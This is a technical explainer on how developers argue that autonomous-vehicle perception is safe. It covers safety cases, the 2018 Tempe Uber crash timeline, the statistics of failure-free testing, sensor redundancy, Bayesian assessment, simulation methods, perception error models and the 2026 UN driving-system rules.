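# Evidence for the safety of autonomous-vehicle perception: simulation, similarity of validation data to real conditions, and run-time monitoring

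## What a perception safety claim says and what counts as evidence for it

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose computer steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Its perception system consists of the sensors and software that detect, classify and locate road users, obstacles, signs and lanes. The vehicle acts on this system's output, so before putting it into traffic, a developer has to show that perception errors will not cause unacceptable harm. Test driving on public roads provides only part of the evidence, because the worst errors are rare and some of the situations that provoke them are too dangerous to stage. Developers therefore add simulation, arguments that their test data resemble real operation, and monitors that check perception while the vehicle drives. They set all of this out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that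 a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### From sensor signals to a list of objects

Most perception systems combine cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records colour and texture, which software can use to read a sign or tell a cyclist from a post, but a single camera gives distance only indirectly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points at accurately known distances. Radar does the same with radio waves. It has a longer range in bad weather and measures speed well, but gives a coarser picture. The test vehicle that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was running in Arizona in 2018 carried one roof lidar with a range of over 100 m, eight radars with ranges of up to 180 m, eleven cameras and twelve short-range ultrasonic sensors, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled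 by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Software, now mostly neural networks trained on labelled recordings, turns these signals into a list of objects, each with a position, speed, heading and class. In Uber's system the classes were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", the last for anything unknown. The software also links detections of the same object over time into a track, a record of its movement. A prediction component uses the class and track to estimate where the object will go, and a planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed.

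Perception can go wrong at each step:

- A missed object is one that is on the road and absent from the list.
- A false object is on the list and absent from the road, such as a "pedestrian" that the software finds in a reflection.
- With a wrong class, the software has found something and misnamed it.
- With a wrong position, the object appears too near, too far or in the neighbouring lane. Errors of size and speed belong here too.
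- Late detection means a correct entry that appears only when the vehicle has little room left to react.

Missed objects and false detections trade off against each other. A detector gives each candidate a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it detects more real pedestrians but also mistakes more reflections for pedestrians. A vehicle that brakes hard for reflections is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

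### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, the Uber vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lights. The vehicle was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second) with its automated driving system in control and one operator in the driver's seat. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software tracked her until the vehicle hit her. The NTSB timeline below lists how the software classified her and what path it predicted for her.

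| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's path |
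| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the vehicle's path |

The wrong classes mattered because the prediction software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever its class changed, and predicted its path afresh. It treated an "other" object as stationary and predicted that an object that kept the class of vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. For four seconds, the software therefore represented a woman walking steadily across the road to the planner as an object either standing in the next lane or travelling along it. The software never classed her as a pedestrian. A stable pedestrian class might have helped, because the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk from the observed speed of an object continually classed as a pedestrian.

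Uber also designed the system to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, which it defined as a situation that called for deceleration above 7 m/s², or for deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, but did not alert the operator. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision afterwards, the system braked. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, without using full braking to soften the impact. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the suppression because of false alarms, but the delay also made late recognition of a real hazard more dangerous.

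Based on the reported figures, the vehicle needed about 42 m to stop from 45 mph within Uber's own braking limits. It was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact, and about 48 m away at 2.6 seconds, when the software first classified her as a bicycle. Without processing delay, ordinary braking begun at either moment could have stopped the vehicle in time. At 1.2 seconds, when the software first placed her fully in the vehicle's path, about 22 m remained, and the vehicle covered most of that distance during the suppression.

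Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and the operator was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when the object's classification changed, and so that it would brake to reduce the severity of a collision. Both changes make the same misclassification less harmful without altering the classifier.

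Because of this dependence on the rest of the vehicle, the number of perception errors is a poor measure of danger. A developer needs to bound dangerous misses, which are perception errors that last long enough, and concern objects near enough, to create a hazard. Misclassifying a cyclist 150 m ahead and correcting the error a tenth of a second later is not a dangerous miss.

### A specimen claim

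A safety case has three parts. The claim states what is supposed to be true of the system. The evidence consists of test results, analyses, field records and the like. The argument gives the reasons why that evidence supports that claim, including the assumptions on which the step depends. A large case splits its top claim ("the vehicle is acceptably safe in this city") into narrower ones, and some of these concern perception. One of them might read as follows, with all its numbers invented for illustration:

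> The perception system has at most one dangerous miss of a pedestrian per 10 million hours of driving on mapped urban streets with speed limits up to 45 mph, dry or wet, by day or under street lighting, without heavy rain or snow. A dangerous miss is a period of more than 0.5 seconds in which a pedestrian within 60 m of the vehicle, and in its path or about to enter it, has no track, a track more than 0.5 m out of place, or a track without a valid velocity.

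The first line states the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of road, weather, light, speed and traffic in which the developer intends the system to drive. The US Department of Transportation introduced the term in its first policy on automated vehicles in 2016. The developer has to prove safety only within the ODD, but for all the conditions it includes. Uber's restrictions in Tempe excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, and set a maximum of 45 mph, but they did not exclude darkness. A safety case for that domain would therefore have had to cover a person crossing a lit road at night.

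The object class is "pedestrian", and a careful author would specify whether that includes a person pushing a bicycle or using a wheelchair. The range is the sum of the 42 m the vehicle needs to stop, the 10 m it covers during the permitted half second, and a margin for processing. A faster road or weaker brakes would require a longer range. The clause on velocity was included because of the Tempe crash, where the software had a track of Herzberg throughout. A claim that counted only missing tracks as failures would have scored that encounter as a success. The permitted rate has to come from a judgement about acceptable risk, which perception testing cannot supply.

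### Why a test score does not establish the claim

Suppose the developer runs the finished system on its validation data, the labelled recordings kept apart from the training data, and the system detects 99% of the pedestrians in individual frames. That score is good, but it is weak evidence for the specimen claim because it does not show how the misses are distributed. At ten frames a second, a dangerous miss means at least five missed frames in a row. A system could score 99% by missing pedestrians independently in one frame in a hundred, in which case five misses in a row would occur in about one in ten billion five-frame sequences. It could also score 99% by missing the same one pedestrian in a hundred, say people in dark coats, in every frame.

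The score also depends on the mix of conditions in the data. The overall error rate is the average of the error rates in each condition, weighted by each condition's share of the data. If a system misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 5% by night, its overall miss rate is about 0.2% on validation data with 2% night scenes, but about 1.6% in a service that does 30% of its driving at night. A developer who knows both mixes can correct for this difference, except for conditions missing from the validation data, where the error rate is unknown.

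Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). Even if accurate, this claim covers a single encounter, which the engineers knew in detail when they revised the software. It does not establish how often the software would identify people correctly and brake in time in other encounters.

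Developers usually turn to simulation when the missing situations are too rare or too dangerous to collect. They can simulate a pedestrian crossing a road with a bicycle a thousand times, varying her speed, her clothing, the lighting and the bags on the handlebars, without endangering anyone. The results are evidence for or against the safety claim only to the extent that simulated sensor data cause the same errors as real data would. Engineers call the difference between a simulated test and the corresponding real one the reality gap.

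Developers use similarity arguments to apply results measured on validation data to real operation. They show either that the validation data contain the conditions of the ODD in about the proportions the vehicle will meet, or, by statistical comparison, that the validation and operational sensor data are alike. Both approaches rest on the unstated assumption that the comparison includes the features that the system's errors depend on. Two data sets can, for example, match in weather, time of day and road type but differ in how many people push bicycles across the road.

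A run-time monitor is meant to catch failures that testing missed. It checks perception inputs or outputs during driving and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback, such as slowing down or stopping. Uber's system changed its classification of Herzberg several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before the impact. A monitor that treated such changes as a warning could have begun to slow the vehicle about 50 m before the impact. Whether such a monitor is practical depends on how often the system reclassifies harmless objects in the same way, since each false alarm interrupts the drive. Uber introduced its one-second suppression because of false alarms.

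### What the standards ask for

Four documents shape how developers build such cases, and they divide the problem by the source of the hazard. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed camera, a memory error or a bug that makes software depart from its specification. The developer lists the hazards a malfunction could cause, rates each by the severity of the harm, the exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to control it, and applies stricter development measures to hazards with higher ratings.

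The Tempe vehicle would have passed that kind of check in one important respect, since its driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards of this sort, which arise when everything works as built but the design is inadequate for the situation. Under the standard, the developer finds the conditions that trigger such inadequacies, reduces the risk from the known ones, and searches for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets a criterion that the developer has set and justified.

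ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements specific to machine learning. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full standard. It calls for safety requirements on the trained model, requirements on the data sets and a controlled process for producing them, an analysis of the model's errors, and an argument that ties these together. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires the safety case itself. It lists many topics that the case must either address or justify omitting, and it calls for independent assessment and for measurements in operation that test whether the claims still hold. None of the four documents specifies how often a perception system may miss a pedestrian.

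### The UN rules of June 2026

These standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to them, but the UN has now adopted regulations that include a safety case. On 24 June 2026, governments in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's (UNECE) World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted global technical rules for systems that perform the whole driving task. The core of these rules is a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

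There are two texts because there are two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, most parties approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a 1998 agreement, whose parties include the United States, produces global technical regulations, which governments then adopt into domestic law.

The text under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, was still formally a draft after the vote. The United Nations (2026), as the treaty's depositary, sent it to the parties on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it will be considered adopted and enter into force the same day, which would be about 30 January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected it to take effect roughly a month after the vote, but the treaty procedure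 rules that out. The parties to the 1998 agreement already established the other text in June, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a registry of vehicle rules that lists the text as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. It binds no manufacturer until a government acts on it. The US regulator, NHTSA (2026), invited comments on the draft and on how it might relate to future domestic action. In July it also began work on updated guidance, which will be voluntary and may include a chapter on safety cases.

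The rules apply to the manufacturer's organisation as well as to the vehicle. A safety management system is a company's processes for finding hazards, assigning responsibility and controlling changes. UN News reports that it must cover the system's full life cycle and undergo an audit. The manufacturer must also show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, using simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and the virtual tools must meet credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal for the global technical regulation, adds that the safety case must show that the system can perform the entire driving task. After approval or sale, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles in service and reports on their performance, and each vehicle records safety-relevant data.

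The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A British proposal of May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have the manufacturer explain how it determines and applies that level. It would allow more than one method, such as a model of a reference driver or a set of expected behaviours. The benchmark does not specify a permitted rate of missed pedestrians, so the manufacturer has to derive one and the authority has to judge the derivation.

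Authorities have not yet settled how they will do so. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has proposed a review of how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole task from perception to decision. Such a model need not produce a list of objects, and without one, assessors could not check a claim about how many pedestrians lack a valid track.

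## How rare a dangerous miss must be, and how much testing can show it

The example claim permits one dangerous miss of a pedestrian in 10 million hours. To justify such a figure, a developer has to analyze traffic and braking to show that this rate keeps the risk of a crash acceptably low. The developer also has to show that the perception system achieves this rate, which takes so much testing that researchers have looked for ways to need less.

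### From a crash target to a permitted rate of misses

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) sets out a formal method for deriving perception requirements. The developer starts with the highest rate of crashes that the safety case allows perception errors to cause, and divides it among hazardous situations, such as turning left across traffic or approaching a stopped car. Within each situation, the crash rate is the product of three quantities: how often the situation occurs, how likely the perception system is to produce a harmful pattern of misses in it, and how likely that pattern is to end in a crash. The developer estimates the first from traffic data and the last from braking analysis, and can then calculate how often the perception system may produce the harmful pattern.

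Part of the budget must be reserved for situations nobody listed. Salay and colleagues suggest basing the reserve on a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. Human drivers were at the wheel in those crashes, though, and an autonomous vehicle may crash in other ways.

Their worked example is a vehicle approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Using simulation and braking calculations, they found that the shortest harmful lapse lasts 0.48 seconds. If the vehicle stops braking 19.65 m from the car and accelerates for that long, even emergency braking comes too late. At ten frames a second, the lapse lasts five frames. The tracker drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row, so the detector must miss the car in at least 14 frames of an approach of at most 55.

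They then tested PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in lidar data, on KITTI, a public data set recorded around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. They treated crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 m) separately.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured share of frames in which the detector missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
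| Upper limit after allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 490 |

Weighting these limits by how often each kind of scene occurs gives an upper limit of one harmful pattern in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues cautiously assume that there is an intersection every 500 m, a stopped car is waiting at each one, and every harmful pattern ends in a crash. A car travelling at 40 km/h would then make 80 approaches an hour, so the upper limit is about one crash every 125 hours.

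Nearly nine-tenths of that limit comes from the crowded scenes, although the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars there than in the other scenes. The limit is high because it is based on three misses in only 67 frames. If enough crowded frames were tested and the measured miss rate stayed the same, the overall limit would fall almost ninefold with no change to the detector.

The same method can turn a target crash rate into a requirement for the detector. Suppose the developer accepts one crash with a stopped car every 10 million hours. At 80 approaches an hour, the harmful pattern can then occur in no more than one approach in 800 million. By the same formula, a detector that misses 3% of frames would achieve this, which is a surprisingly small improvement on 5%.

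The requirement looks so easy to meet because the formula treats the 14 misses as independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this is wrong for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car in one frame will probably miss it in all the others. If one stopped car in a thousand went undetected in every frame, the harmful pattern would occur in one approach in a thousand, however well the detector handled the other cars.

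### How many encounters without a failure

Counting whole encounters avoids that assumption. An encounter begins when a pedestrian comes within the range given in the claim and ends when she leaves it. It counts as a failure if it contains a dangerous miss. If the vehicle averages one encounter an hour, a limit of one dangerous miss in 10 million hours allows one failure in 10 million encounters. On busier streets, the permitted rate per encounter would be lower.

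Suppose the system fails with probability p in each encounter, independently of the others. The probability of n encounters without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when pn equals −ln 0.05, or about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n encounters without a failure is about 3/n. Bringing this limit down to one in 10 million takes about 30 million encounters without a failure, or 46 million for 99% confidence. If one failure occurs, the number for 95% confidence rises to 47 million.

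The 95% confidence level means that a system exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in 20. It is not the probability that the tested system is safe, which also depends on what the developer knew beforehand.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance an autonomous vehicle would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the same speed, the 30 million hours for the specimen claim would be 750 million miles.

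Showing that a vehicle is better than human drivers takes even more testing. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists three estimates of the miles needed: 5 billion for a 20% improvement (RAND), 5 billion for 50% (Volvo) and 30 billion for 99.9% (Mobileye). It criticizes all three for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

The 3/n bound holds only for independent trials, and successive video frames are not independent because they show the same person in the same coat under the same street light. A camera taking 30 frames a second records 30 million frames in under 280 hours, but these can't be counted as 30 million independent trials. For the detector that scored 99% on individual frames, the probability of ten misses in a row is 10⁻²⁰ if its errors are independent and 10⁻² if they are fully correlated.

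A real detector falls somewhere between these extremes, depending on what causes its errors. Salay and colleagues treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, whereas a car with a poorly reflective surface reflects badly in every frame. The network itself can also make misses persist. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) describes features inside a pedestrian detector that were active for at least 80% of unmasked pedestrians, but for no more than 25% when the lower half of the body was masked. A detector that relied on such features might miss a person behind a parked car for as long as the car hid their legs.

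The developer also needs to know what was on the road, because a miss that nobody notices counts as a success. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated the cost of labelling enough data to show directly that a perception system is much safer than German drivers. In their most favourable case, they start from 250 million km per fatal accident and treat frames taken ten metres apart as roughly independent. They then multiply by 3 for the statistical bound, by 10 because people would expect the system to be safer than a human driver, and by 2 because perception is allowed only half of the permitted risk.

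The result is 1.5 trillion frames. Labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019, if each frame took five minutes and labellers earned the German minimum wage. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that several of these factors are rough assumptions. A stronger neural network could supply many of the labels more cheaply, but it might miss the same people as the system under test.

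### Redundant sensors

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has argued for dividing the sensors into channels and testing each one separately. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz et al., 2017) sets a target of one in a billion per hour for the probability that a failure such as a sensing mistake causes an accident that is the vehicle's fault. Without further assumptions, testing whether a system meets this target would take more than a billion hours, about as much time as 3.3 million American drivers spend on the road in a year. If the channels were independent, less testing would be needed, because the developer could test each to a modest standard and multiply their failure rates.

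*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives figures for a design with one channel of cameras and another of radar and lidar. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, which is better than the target of one failure in 10 million hours. A test without failures then has to run for about 30,000 hours per channel, compared with 30 million hours for a single system.

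How much testing redundancy saves depends on how often the channels fail together. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian with probability 10⁻⁸. If the second misses 5% of the pedestrians that the first misses, the probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 500 times higher. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require only that joint failures occur at most c times as often as independence would imply, so the developer has to justify a value for c, which is 500 in this example. Redundancy also increases false alarms if the vehicle brakes whenever either channel reports a pedestrian, because it then brakes for the false detections of both.

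Gottschalk and colleagues describe the same problem using the correlation between the two channels' errors, ρ, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the channels always fail together. For two channels with the same small miss rate p, the joint miss rate is approximately ρp + p². The 5% overlap corresponds to a ρ of about 0.05. The developer gets most of the benefit of independence only if ρ is about as small as p, which is 0.0001 in this example.

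They measured far higher values in pairs of small networks that classify images. On handwritten letters, ρ was 0.71 for networks trained on the same data and 0.58 for networks trained on separate data. On small colour photographs, the figures were about 0.73 and 0.65. Using different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference. The correlation was close to 1 among the images the networks classified most confidently, so even agreement between two confident networks is weak evidence that they are right.

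Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty for shared errors. This lowered the correlation, but a strong penalty made the individual networks much less accurate. Giving five networks different views of a three-dimensional digit worked better, lowering the average correlation to about 0.25. Even at that correlation, two channels that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 would both miss the same pedestrian in about one case in 40,000.

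Gottschalk and colleagues stress that these results are preliminary. The networks misclassified roughly 10% to 35% of the images, whereas a safety case concerns very rare errors. Two views of a digit also differ less than a camera image and a radar signal. The experiments are still good evidence against assuming that separately trained networks fail independently. Researchers do not yet know how strongly the errors of real cameras, lidars and radars are correlated.

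Measuring that correlation precisely enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. To show that the overlap is at most 5%, the developer needs 60 cases, by the 3/n bound, in which the first channel misses a pedestrian and the second detects the pedestrian every time. The first channel misses one pedestrian in 10,000, so this takes about 600,000 encounters. Testing the combined miss rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ directly also takes 600,000. Gottschalk and colleagues derive the general result for two channels. The developer can therefore test less only if other evidence, such as an analysis of what makes each sensor fail, supports the claim of low overlap.

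### Adding evidence from before the test

The calculations so far use only the vehicle's test record. Conservative Bayesian inference adds the evidence the developer had before the test. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed it for systems such as those that shut down nuclear reactors.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates and updates it with the test results. When testing produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the starting distribution, which the assessor can rarely justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of the assessor's prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some value ε. It then uses whichever starting distribution consistent with that statement gives the least favourable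 result.

For a test without failures, the least favourable distribution places the 90% exactly at ε, and the remaining 10% just above p, the rate that the developer wants to claim. A system much worse than p would probably have failed during the test, but one just above p is hard to expose. With a prior confidence of θ, the confidence after n failure-free miles that the rate is no higher than p is:

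θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to RAND's question, with ε set at one-hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the vehicle's death rate is no higher than ε needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence needs 476 million. At 50%, the formula gives about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure.

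The advantage disappears once deaths occur. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if 43 people die during the test, showing that the vehicles are 20% better than human drivers takes 79 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, compared with RAND's 5 billion. No number of miles can support a claim that the failure rate is lower than ε, because the prior statement gives no reason to believe it is that low.

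The result for a clean test is only as reliable as the 90% confidence it assumes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety mechanisms that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods. This works better for braking than for perception. A mechanism that can stop the vehicle still has to detect the pedestrian, and developers use machine learning because simpler methods do not detect pedestrians reliably enough.

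The formula also assumes that failures in different miles are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that Bayesian assessment does not need that assumption.

### What an update does to the evidence

A test record is evidence about the software version that produced it, but developers change their software often. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, updated its software during the 51 months of public testing the paper covers. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* takes the strict view that validation must start again after an update.

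Zhao and colleagues (2020) propose a compromise in which the assessor also states their confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim above. The table shows how much further the new version must drive without a death to support the same claim.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles |
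|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The assessor's original 90% confidence applied directly to the old version, but it carries over to the new one only through the weaker claim that the change probably did no harm. More driving with the old version helps only up to a point, because a very long clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, which makes it more plausible that the new one is worse. The same calculation applies when the developer moves an unchanged vehicle to another city.

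Even 99% is a strong claim for a retrained perception network, because teaching a detector to recognise people pushing bicycles may make it worse at recognising people in wheelchairs. The developer needs evidence that this has not happened.

In December 2025, a co-author of the 2020 paper defended this kind of calculation in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list. He agreed that the assumption of unchanged conditions is normally wrong, but argued that the calculation can still be used to identify claims that would be too optimistic even under ideal conditions.

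Developers can run each new version of a perception system on old recordings, an advantage perception has over the rest of the driving system. In Salay and colleagues' method, a new detector changes only the measured miss rates and the figures calculated from them, while the test data and the structure of the argument stay the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise propose recording many human drivers and retesting the sensing system offline after every major update. However, the recordings become less useful with each reuse, as developers tune the system to the failures it has already shown. If a new camera or lidar produces different data, developers also have to record the encounters again.

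## How simulation tests a perception system

Recordings have another limit as test material, because the vehicle in them cannot respond to the software's commands. Suppose Uber's engineers had replayed the Tempe recording to revised software that braked 3.9 seconds before the impact. The images would still have shown the vehicle approaching Herzberg at 45 mph, because the recorded vehicle did not brake. In an open-loop test like this one, the software processes a fixed sequence of inputs, and engineers compare its output with the correct labels. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the vehicle according to the software's commands and calculates what the sensors would pick up from the new position.

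An open-loop test is enough to count the periods in which a nearby pedestrian has no valid track. A closed-loop test is needed to show whether the vehicle stops for the pedestrian and how its driving affects perception. For example, a vehicle that slows early has more time to correct a perception error.

### Where the sensor data come from

Developers can replay real sensor data, generate artificial data, or leave the sensors out of the simulation. The choice determines which claims a test can support.

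| Method | What is modelled | What comes from reality | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based rendering | Streets, people, light, laser and radar reflections, sensors | Measurements used to calibrate the models | How the whole system handles a situation, if the result does not depend on fine sensor detail |
| Replay | Nothing | The complete sensor data | What a software version detects in recorded encounters |
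| Neural reconstruction | Views from new positions, and any added objects | The look and layout of a recorded scene | What would have happened if the vehicle had driven slightly differently |
| Generative world model | The whole sensor stream | Training videos and drives, sometimes a starting recording | That a situation nobody recorded deserves further testing |
| Perception error model | Errors in the list of objects | Error statistics from labelled recordings | How often known kinds of error lead the planner into danger |

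Physics-based rendering starts from a three-dimensional model of a street. For a camera, the program calculates how light from the sun and street lamps reflects off each surface into the lens. For lidar, it follows each laser pulse to a surface and uses the distance, angle and material to calculate the strength of the returning signal. Radar is more complicated to simulate because radio waves can bounce between cars, barriers and the road before they return. Engineers can vary everything in the scene, and they get exact labels without labeling the data by hand because the program placed the objects.

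This method's weakness is that it only approximates the street and the sensor. If the program gives a dark coat the wrong reflectivity, the simulated lidar may detect a pedestrian whom the real one would miss. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, add that the method takes a lot of computing because a simulated camera must produce images at the real camera's resolution and frame rate. They considered physics-based sensor simulation not yet developed enough for testing perception.

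*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a closed-loop example from DENSO, a car-parts maker. A car parks itself at up to 2.8 m/s while two pedestrians walk out from the parking spaces, the nearer one possibly hiding the other. The simulator renders the camera images, a neural network detects the people, an emergency braking function reacts, and a model of the car's dynamics calculates its movement. But Esen and Liao trained and tested the detector on images from the same simulator. A detector can do well on such a test by relying on peculiarities of the simulated images, so its score is weak evidence of how it would perform with a real camera.

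Neural reconstruction builds the scene from a recorded drive. 3D Gaussian splatting, a common version, represents the scene as a very large number of small translucent blobs. The program adjusts their position, shape and colour until views from the recorded positions match the recorded images. It can then produce views from nearby positions, which allows closed-loop tests around a real event. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that the images are still synthetic, even though the program learned their appearance from real measurements. The images are least reliable where the recording has gaps, such as the side of a parked van that the cameras never saw.

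Generative world models can simulate scenes that differ more from the recording. These neural networks learn from large amounts of video to produce the next moment of a scene, given the vehicle's actions. In February, Waymo (2026) announced one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. After further training, it produces lidar data for Waymo's own sensors as well as camera images. Engineers can set the vehicle's driving actions and the layout of the road and traffic, and can use written instructions to change the weather or create a whole scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. The company says the model stays realistic on routes far from the original drive, where Gaussian splatting does not. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into simulated camera and lidar data.

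The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement. The scenes that make the model attractive would also be the hardest to evaluate. If Waymo's vehicles have never driven near a tornado, nobody has a lidar recording to compare with the generated one. Even when the model starts from dashcam footage, it has to infer the lidar data from the video. A failure in a generated scene can therefore give engineers a reason to investigate, but a success is weak evidence that the real sensors would have coped.

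### Injecting perception errors directly

A perception error model does without sensor data. The simulator already knows where every simulated object is, and the error model turns this correct list into the kind of flawed list that the perception system would have produced. Piazzoni and colleagues write this as

PEM(W) ≈ W + E

where W is the true list of objects and E is the perception error. The planner receives the flawed list and drives accordingly.

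To build their model, they ran the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on nuScenes, a public data set of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. They compared Apollo's output with the nuScenes labels, which are provided twice a second. The model divides the vehicle's surroundings into zones 10 m deep and 30 degrees wide, with four levels of visibility in each. For each combination of zone and visibility level, it contains the probability that a detected object stays detected at the next step, the probability that a missed object is found, and a normal distribution of errors in distance and direction.

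Piazzoni and colleagues fitted separate models for the camera alone, the lidar alone, and camera, lidar and radar together, then simulated each one 500 times in three situations. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the vehicle came within a metre of her in 99.2% of runs with the camera model and in none with the other two. The detection rate alone would not have revealed this difference, because the camera model detected her about as often as the others did. However, it put her so far out of place that the planner did not predict a collision. Adding a slow car ahead reduced the figure for the camera model to 59%, because the vehicle then drove more slowly.

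These results depend on whether the model reproduces the software's pattern of errors. It calculates the chance of a miss from the object's zone, its visibility and whether the software missed it one step earlier, so it cannot represent a lasting property such as a dark coat. Suppose a detector always misses one pedestrian in 100, and misses the others at random in 1% of frames. In a model of this form fitted to that detector, a missed pedestrian would be missed again at the next step about half the time. The model would put the chance of ten misses in a row at about one in 22,000, when the true figure is one in 100. The labelling interval is also too coarse to test the specimen claim's half-second threshold, because one missed label can mean a lapse of almost any length up to a second.

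*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network as a more flexible error model and reports that it imitates modern detectors more faithfully than earlier models. The researchers used it to search for realistic errors that would mislead a planner, and these errors raised the planner's collision rate by up to 85%. Many error models, including the one by Piazzoni and colleagues, leave out false objects, so they cannot show whether the vehicle brakes for reflections. None of these models suits an end-to-end system that has no list of objects to corrupt.

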